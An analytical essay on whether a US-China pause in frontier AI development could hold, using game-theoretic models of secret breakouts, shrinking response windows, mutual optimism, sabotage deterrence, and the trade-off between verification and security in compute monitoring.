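An advantage in moving first creates the same problem in a less obvious way. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first, so negotiating shifts power to the rival. A state that keeps to an AI pause likewise gives its rival the chance to break out first. If moving first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent and conflict destroys a tenth of the prize, then moving first is worth 50.4 percent of the prize, so neither state will be content with half.

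Leaders may also gain from breaking a promise that serves their country. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power expects a victory to help it stay there. Suppose the country has a 60 percent chance of winning, fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, and whichever faction governs keeps 70 percent of what the country gets. If victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of staying in power from 50 to 80 percent, the faction can expect 33.5 percent of the prize from fighting. It can expect only 32 percent from the best peaceful deal the rival would accept, even though the country as a whole would get 64 percent from that deal and an average of 54 percent from fighting. A government that has promised voters it will win the AI race could be in a similar position.

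### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a formal model to try to determine how long a pause in AI development could hold if either side could break it in secret. The model is meant to test agreements like the one proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

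Each state either pauses or advances, which gives four possible payoffs:

- *C*, for cooperation, if both states pause.
- *T*, for breakout, if the state advances in secret and its rival does not respond.
- *R*, for race, if both advance.
- *S*, for waiting, if the state pauses while its rival advances.

In Gan's baseline, survival is worth 1 to a state, full control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4, and a catastrophe destroys both. A state's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe × (1 + 4 × the state's share of control), minus its costs.

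| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (*C*) | 10 percent | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout (*T*) | 20 percent | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race (*R*) | 40 percent | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (*S*) | 20 percent | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, yet both prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

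Monitoring can change this. Before the pause starts, the two states agree on a monitoring rate *m*, the average number of findings per month that inspections would produce if one of them cheated. Each pays *ηm*, where *η* is the cost per unit of monitoring. The response window *w* is the number of months in which the other state can still answer a breakout. The chance of detecting a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the other state does detect it in time, it restarts its own program, and both end up with *R*.

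A state will comply if *C* is at least as good as the gamble of cheating:

*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*) *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) *R*.

Solving for *m* gives the least monitoring that deters cheating, ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*. But a state will pay for monitoring only if cooperation is still better than a race after the bill, so *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/*η*. Cooperation is therefore possible when, for both states,

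ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

Gan sets *w* at 12 months and *η* at 27. Deterrence then requires ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. Each state would accept up to 1.5/27, or 0.0556, so the pause can hold.

The monitoring this requires is surprisingly weak. It would catch cheating in time in only 32 percent of cases, and a finding would take about 31 months on average. That is enough because successful cheating has a payoff of 3.2, which is 0.7 more than cooperating, while getting caught reduces the payoff to 1.0.

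This makes cheating unprofitable, but it doesn't make the other side safe, because if a state cheated anyway, the breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted nine in ten breakouts to fail would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either state would pay for.

### Why the pause runs down

In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, so the leader has 12 months to respond. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81 percent of the follower's progress at first comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

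The window shrinks during the pause even if everybody complies, because companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating in the second year would close the same gap faster than one that starts on the first day.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
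|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than accept the monitoring. The two limits on *m* meet in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but their burden would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

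President Eisenhower had a similar worry about deterring the Soviet Union. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ready indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or some form of dictatorship. A state may abandon a peaceful arrangement because guarding it is too expensive, even if its rival has never broken it.

Gan chose the payoffs, the catastrophe risks and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader.

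The date depends heavily on these inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if either a state needs two months to restart its program after a finding or computing power doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement that also committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader would last until month 25.5, because it would make cooperation safer and so more valuable. The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust than any of these dates, since it follows from growing computing power and a fixed gap.

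A less visible assumption is that a state loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If all that matters is reaching that level first, the follower gains nothing by cheating. The model fits a contest in which even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because the state that has it could use it at once.

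### When both sides expect to win

In Gan's model, two states divide control and their expected shares must add up to 100 percent, which leaves out mutual optimism. The extension below, which is not Gan's, assumes that each state expects 70 percent of control from a race and keeps the other inputs unchanged. Each state then values a race at 0.6 × (1 + 0.7 × 4) − 0.8, or 1.48, instead of 1.0. The effect on the agreement depends on what share each state expects under the pause.

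Suppose each state thinks the pause would preserve its 70 percent, as a state that signed a freeze to protect its lead presumably does. *C* then rises to 0.9 × 3.8 − 0.2 = 3.22, slightly more than the 3.2 from a successful breakout, so neither state wants to cheat, even if nobody is watching. A breakout would add the remaining 30 percent of control, but it would also double the risk of catastrophe and cost more.

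Now suppose the pause leaves the two states with equal shares, as a ceiling might by letting the follower catch up. *C* stays at 2.5 and the race is still worth 1.48, so each state gains only 1.02 by cooperating. Deterrence now requires ln(1.72/1.02)/12 = 0.0435 findings a month, but neither state will accept more than 1.02/27 = 0.0378. The deal fails, although both states would much prefer a joint pause to a race if they could trust each other without having to check.

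| Beliefs about control | *C* | *T* | *R* | Monitoring needed | Most each would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each in a race and under the pause | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 70 percent each in a race, and the pause preserves it | 3.22 | 3.20 | 1.48 | None | 0.0644 |
| 70 percent each in a race, but half under the pause | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.48 | 0.0435 | 0.0378 |

Small changes in the assumptions would reverse both results. Under the freeze, *C* exceeds *T* only if each state expects more than 69.4 percent of control. A state slightly more confident in its engineers might put the risk of advancing alone at 15 percent instead of 20, which would raise *T* to 3.45 and restore the temptation. A 12 percent chance of detection would be enough to remove this weak temptation. Under the pause with equal shares, cutting the cost of monitoring from 27 to 23 would make the deal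 hold at the start.

A state that believes it leads may therefore be a more reliable partner in a freeze than one that thinks the contest is even, but its rival may not realize this. If Washington puts its own chances at 70 percent and assumes that Beijing agrees, it will think Beijing puts its chances at only 30 percent. Deterring Beijing would then take 0.063 findings a month, and Beijing would agree to at most 0.047, so Washington would expect it to cheat. Beijing, reasoning the same way, would expect the same of Washington. Both would be wrong because each overlooked the other's optimism, and neither could trust the other without knowing that they disagree about who leads.

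Gan finds that if both sides agree that a race would give the leader 60 percent of control and the follower 40, the pause can last only until month 2.9. The follower has less to gain from cooperating, so it is more tempted to defect.

### When the cushion is thinner than both think

A government that believes it is well ahead will also think it has a long time to respond to a breakout, but it may have little time if the two programs are more alike than it realizes. Gan examines followers that are six months behind in capability but rely less on learning from the leader and more on their own research.

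| The follower | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Gets 41 percent from the leader | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Relies on its own research, with half the leader's computing power | 6.0 months | Never |
| Relies on its own research, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 months | Never |

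A follower learns less and less from a leader that has paused, but its own research speeds up as it installs more chips. Two followers that look equally far behind can therefore pose very different threats.

In another example extending Gan's figures, suppose both governments assume a 12-month cushion, but the follower secretly has as much computing power as the leader and could catch up in 4.4 months. With the baseline payoffs, the two states settle on 0.032 findings a month, but deterrence requires 0.087. The chance of catching the follower in time is 13 percent, not the 32 percent they expect. Cheating is worth about 2.91 to the follower, compared with 2.5 for keeping its promise. With better information, the states would not have signed the agreement, because neither would have accepted more than 0.056 findings a month.

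The mistake does no harm as long as the follower makes it too, because a follower that thinks it needs 12 months expects to gain nothing by cheating and so complies. The mistake becomes dangerous if the follower knows its own computing power better than the leader does, or discovers during the pause how fast it could move.

If the two states are exactly level, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day. Gan therefore asks how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, the pause can hold until month 22.8.

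Mutual optimism makes matters worse. If a 12-month lead is decisive and two level rivals each believe they are six months ahead, each will think a breakout needs only about six more months to succeed. That is less than the 6.89 months the agreement requires, so both are tempted to break a pause that would have held if they had known they were level. The temptation disappears if each also expects to keep 70 percent of control under the pause, because even a breakout certain to succeed would then be worth slightly less than complying.

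### Whether cheating pays at all

Gan assumes that a successful breakout is better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Each state does best by matching what its rival does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement and that verification could be far from perfect.

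The prisoner's dilemma is a commitment problem by Powell's definition, but the trust dilemma is not. Two states in a trust dilemma can reach the best outcome without binding themselves if each believes the other will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, rivals might go to war to stop the project. Developers would also be more likely to lose control of the system, because only extremely fast progress could produce such an advantage. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overthrow their own country's democracy.

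The main point of dispute is thus how dangerous it is to race alone. Under Gan's formulas, with equal shares of control, a breakout is worth less than cooperation once the risk of catastrophe from advancing alone is above 34 percent. Gan assumes that risk is 20 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. They then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival that can steal models or sabotage projects. With that change, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

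Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter, but that order includes a tie. A government confident of its lead, and of what the lead would bring, could restore the 4, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Optimism is also a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument. They concede that the United States might race without provoking a war if China thought its own chances were good enough, although they consider a race that close very dangerous. So if both sides expect to win, the fear of war gives them less reason to hold back. A state planning a secret breakout may also discount the risk of war, because a rival won't attack a project it doesn't know about.

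How much trust an agreement needs is also less clear than the one-in-nine figure suggests. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards either outcome as the worst possible, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. If this example is closer to how governments think, verification would have to be very good after all.

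A more dangerous race does not always make an agreement easier to keep. In Gan's model, each state deters the other from cheating by threatening to restart its own program. But a state that thinks a joint race would probably end in catastrophe may prefer to keep waiting even if the other cheats. With the baseline payoffs, it prefers to wait when the risk of catastrophe from a joint race is above 53 percent. Gan's full simulation puts that risk at 80 percent for a race that begins at the start of the pause. In that simulation, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

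Whether a state keeps its promise depends on the source of the danger as well as its size. If advancing alone is almost as dangerous as racing, a state does better to keep its promise as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. If most of the danger comes from two competitors rushing, a state may be tempted to cheat because it expects to advance carefully on its own, and its rival may be too afraid of a race to respond.

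Monitoring can narrow the difference between the two views. Once it is strong enough to deter cheating, a state in Gan's model can also reasonably show restraint if its rival does. But two states that each expect the other to cheat will still both race.

### Threatening to disable a breakout

In Gan's model, a state caught cheating faces nothing worse than the race that would have happened anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a harsher threat. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly if they could and openly if they had to. A state that expected this would not try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

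*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that something like nuclear deterrence already exists for AI, because large AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect. The paper doubts that a voluntary halt would last. Without verification, it argues, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own, and without the threat of force some states would break their word. Inspections could still be useful, in the paper's view, because the threat of sabotage would give each state a reason to accept them, so that rivals did not mistake an ordinary AI service for a bid for dominance.

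A credible threat of this kind would make a pause easier to sustain. Suppose we extend Gan's model again so that a state caught cheating in time ends up with 0 instead of 1.0. A 22 percent chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and the pause could hold beyond month 24.

Making the threat credible is the hard part. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that states would have to agree on clear red lines that each could monitor, and that a state making the threat would need the ability and the will to carry it out. It adds that security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the work and intervene. It isn't obvious that any level of security meets both conditions, or that a state would deliberately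 leave its most valuable project exposed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that as AI projects become better protected, covert methods may stop working and leave only military attack. A government that wrongly concluded its rival was training a forbidden system might then start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce this risk by having states make clear in advance how they would respond to each step, but such warnings work only if leaders on both sides believe them.

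Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the threat to weaken over time, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state make dangerous progress without a large, visible data centre. The same process shortens the window in Gan's model, so sabotage might only delay the end of an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades either, but they hope states will use the time to build up verification.

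Mutual optimism weakens the threat further. A state that thinks it is comfortably ahead has little reason to risk a war over a project it expects to outpace. Its rival may guess this and conclude that a breakout would go unpunished. The threat becomes most credible when a state realizes it is losing, but by then its rival's project may be almost finished.

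## Can compliance be verified without exposing each side's strengths?

Inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn how the other side's program works. In Gan's model, states pay for monitoring, and the cost limits how much of it they accept. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this cost is negligible compared with that of an arms race. They think states are deterred instead by the military advantage that inspections give the other side.

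Verification involves what researchers call the transparency–security trade-off. A deal must be transparent enough to deter cheating, but secure enough that the inspecting side would not do better to abandon it and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

### How much inspection a deal can bear

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers B a share of what they dispute. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and, if it accepts the offer, whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. A detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open to monitoring, and never gets a false alarm.

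Under a closed deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites. The deal saves the two sides an amount *S* compared with having no deal, and A can use this saving to reward B for complying. B loses the reward if A catches it, or if it succeeds in arming and so reveals that it cheated. A closed deal is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here *W* is what B can get once it is armed, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, and *δ* is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth today. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

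Suppose each period's benefits are worth 1 and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. Conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 3, so a deal saves 2. An armed B would get 8. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. B's expected gain from cheating is then 0.8, and its expected loss is 0.36 + 1.44*τ*, where *τ* is the share of failed attempts that A detects. To deter B, A must detect at least 31 percent of them. If A's spies would detect only 10 percent, a closed deal fails.

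B could let inspectors in. If they learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would be enough to sustain the deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors may also learn where B is vulnerable, which would help A in a conflict. The deal then holds only if A prefers it to attacking with that knowledge and B prefers it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. In the example, both conditions can hold only if A's value from conflict stays below about 6.1.

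The table shows what happens if every ten percentage points of detection above the 10 percent that spies provide shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

| Shift from B to A per ten points | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection the deal can bear | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 percent | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 37 percent | 66 percent | Yes |
| 0.4 | 51 percent | 38 percent | No |

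The detection needed also rises, because a better-informed A will concede less to B, and successful cheating then looks better by comparison.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if verification did not expose each side's strengths, a deal would be possible even if a state could respond to cheating only slowly, because it would respond just as slowly without a deal. This reasoning is less convincing for an AI pause. If the leader stops its own program and its rival cheats, the leader loses ground it would have kept by racing, so it needs enough time to respond as well as good detection.

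### Inspections in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but the United States believed they were continuing and invaded in 2003.

American intelligence could not have settled the question alone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear program before the Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological program for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington.

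But Washington was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The office that concealed the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so interviews with its staff would have exposed his security arrangements. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

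The case is good evidence that an innocent state may refuse inspections, but weaker evidence that the trade-off alone prevented a deal. Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to be permanent. An American government that wanted Saddam gone also might not have been satisfied with a clean report. The danger would be different for Beijing or Washington, because AI inspections would threaten a country's technical secrets more than its leader's life.

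### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see.

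They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Military use | Spread | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships between the world wars | Agreements without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
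| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | Repeated talks failed |

Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear sites are usually isolated from other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little there about the country's conventional forces.

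Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" and put AI in it. Any sign that a system has a military purpose would probably be hidden in its code, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. For these reasons, they expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and they suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capability. But other states could then respond only after the damage is done, which works poorly if the first violation could be decisive.

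Their forecast fits a ban on military AI better than a cap on all large training runs. Inspectors enforcing a general cap would need to know only how much computing power went into a model, not whether it was meant for weapons or medicine. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the years between the wars, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a limit on mechanized armies. It would also have deprived the economy of those vehicles. A general cap on AI would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on military AI, but it would sacrifice some of AI's economic value.

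AI's wide integration remains a problem under a general cap, because a data centre that trains models may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing power was used as its owner says, and that nobody is using large amounts of undeclared computing power. Evidence could come from security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

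Some of these methods are much closer to being usable than others. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also think most methods need years of research, but they point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. The table draws on all three works for readiness, and its last column is inferred from what inspectors would have to see.

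| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | What it reveals about a program's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How much computing power a site has | Ready | Little, if inspectors see only the hardware |
| Measuring power use | Roughly how hard a site is working | Ready for rough checks | The scale and timing of large runs |
| Locating chips remotely | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Almost nothing |
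| Checking training records | Whether training happened as declared | Needs research | Data and methods, unless the check is confidential |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether chips kept to agreed rules | Needs research | In principle, only whether they complied |
| Testing models | What a model can do | The science is immature | The capability itself |
| Interviewing staff | Anything the staff know | Ready | Possibly a great deal |

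Inspectors need little more than access to count chips. They would visit a declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

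Finding existing undeclared chips is the weakest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a search by the research group Epoch AI, which identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. The search covered only large sites and used public sources, so governments could presumably find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first verification task to become unmanageable if dangerous systems come to need less computing power.

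A server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges such a system affordable but not cheap. It recommends adding physical inspections to follow up leads, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET designed its proposal for American export controls. A third party certified by the US government would run the servers, which Beijing would be very unlikely to accept in a treaty.

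Checking training records is more complicated. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model and records a digital fingerprint of each one. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the training and run them again. If the results match, the declared training probably took place. The inspectors can then add up the work they have verified and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a month, and inspectors can account for 285,000. At 15,000 unexplained chip-days a month, a forbidden run that needs a million chip-days would take more than five years.

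Running the training again requires the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose doing this in a data centre that both sides have verified, using methods that keep each side's information private. They think states cannot verify rules on AI development today, but could after five years of serious effort by combining this approach with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

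There is some political interest in making that effort. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which promotes such tools. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other scholars, published a survey of the options, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). They call for mutually trusted research on verification and acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

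### Hardware that both sides could trust

The most ambitious proposal is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A separate processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors what the chip does. It can prove, for example, that the chip was not used in any training run above an agreed size, without revealing the model.

A rival would have to believe that the processor has no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several ways to build this confidence. The two sides could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed, so each side would need to trust only its own processor. In the paper's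 illustration, duplication might raise the added cost from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

The two sides would also have to watch the factories and test finished devices. If testers closely examined one device in every thousand, chosen at random, and this always revealed any problem, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a compromised batch of 1,000 devices. For a batch of 5,000, the chance would be over 99 percent.

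Such hardware is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, before the AI Futures Project's proposed pause would begin in 2035. An agreement signed much earlier would depend on inspectors, cameras and intelligence, which reveal more about each side's strengths.

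### When both sides fear theft

A state that is sure it leads has reason to fear that inspectors will steal its methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that even a lead of months could matter, especially if progress accelerates. It favors cooperation on nontechnical subjects, such as risk management frameworks.

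Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know how much inspections would help the inspector. Two states that each claim the lead would disagree about this. In the earlier example, suppose A thinks it has little to learn from B, so it expects a shift of 0.2 for each ten percentage points of detection, while B thinks highly of its own methods and expects 0.4. A believes a deal would work with detection anywhere between 37 and 66 percent, but B believes no deal would work and refuses. A may then conclude that B plans to cheat, because A doesn't think B has anything else to hide.

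Mutual optimism also makes compensation harder. Suppose a limit on AI is worth 0.05 to each state, but inspections would leak methods in both directions. If the two agree about who leads, the leader might expect to lose 0.08 from the leaks and the follower to gain 0.08. The leader would refuse these terms because it expects a net loss of 0.03. But the follower expects a net gain of 0.13, so it could offer something in return, such as accepting a lower cap. If both think they lead, each expects a net loss of 0.03, and neither expects a gain it could use to compensate the other.

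A state that is bluffing about its lead would also refuse inspections, since inspectors might discover its weakness. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of whether a program is strong, weak or breaking the rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, predicted that concerns over access, security and relative advantage would complicate even talks about AI safety.

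### Whether checks of computing power are narrow enough

Inspectors could arguably check computing power without learning much about capability, because counting the chips in a building reveals little about the algorithms that run on them. Under their 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

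Researchers are trying to make AI checks similarly narrow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, instead of placing a device on every chip. The record would help inspectors later confirm what the machines had done, without requiring a processor that both sides trust.

Narrow checks should greatly reduce the risk that inspectors steal a state's methods, but they would still reveal some sensitive information. If inspectors confirmed that a Chinese laboratory had used a tenth as many operations as an American one to produce an equally good model, the United States would learn that the Chinese methods were much more efficient, though not how they worked. A verified list of data centres would also show a rival which sites to attack, which matters if states plan to deter breakouts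 by sabotage.

A bigger difficulty is that narrow checks work only on computing power that inspectors know about. The fingerprinting proposal doesn't cover undeclared computing power. To search for it, governments would need interviews, intelligence and access to suspicious buildings, the kinds of scrutiny that a state with secrets most wants to avoid. So the reply is persuasive for declared data centres but much less so for hidden ones.

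### Which design gives a cheat the smaller head start

Even narrow checks have to leave enough time to respond, and that time shrinks during a pause. Gan notes that a requirement to respond within a year might suit the first day of a pause but not its second year, and suggests tightening the requirement over time, scheduling an earlier restart or adding other safeguards. Tightening it would probably mean more intrusive inspections, and a state that could barely tolerate the first ones might refuse them.

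Hardware design also affects how long a defector stays ahead. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that could use flexHEGs. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips provide proof of how they were used, and governments decide how to respond to violations. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden uses. Their analysis finds that a defector gets a smaller head start under the verification-based design, even though automatic blocks sound safer.

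One likely reason is that the blocks also restrain compliant states. If one state breaks out, the others may have to unlock their own chips before they can restart. Some designs would require several governments, possibly including the cheat, to approve the unlocking. Suppose either design reveals a breakout after two months, and unlocking the chips takes another two. The cheat's head start is then two months under the verification-based agreement and four under the ruleset-based one. In Gan's model, a delay of this size greatly shortens the pause.

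Automatic blocks have two advantages that this comparison leaves out. A state has to defeat them before it can cheat, which may discourage it from trying. They may also require less reporting, because the other side needs to know only that the block is working. So a state worried about its secrets might prefer the blocks, even though they would slow its own response to a breakout. The agreement could lift every state's blocks automatically once inspectors confirmed a violation, but then a single mistaken finding would restart the race.

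## Would it help if both sides learned who is really ahead?

Narrow inspections are meant to prove compliance without revealing how strong each side is. If mutual optimism is what blocks a deal, revealing that strength could help, but states also use what they know about each other to decide how recklessly to race.

### A race between speed and safety

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

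A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins and the technology works. The parameter *η* measures enmity. When it equals 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The better performer doesn't always win. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead affects the outcome. At *m* = 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning, so the race is mostly luck. At *m* = 20, the same lead gives an 88 percent chance.

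Suppose two states know they are level, and both choose safety level *s*. If one cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, where *m* is decisiveness. Winning instead of losing is worth *ηs* to it, where *η* is enmity. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of causing a disaster rises by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 2/(*ηm*). If that number is above 1, both states choose complete safety. With enmity at 0.9 and decisiveness at 6, each chooses a safety level of 0.37, and the risk of disaster is 63 percent.

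The table compares this case with one in which both states know that one of them is well ahead. Its values are calculated from the model's formulas, with enmity set at 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk if both know they are level | Risk if both know one is 0.8 more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 percent | 0 | 6 percent |
| 6 | 65 percent | 63 percent | 25 percent |
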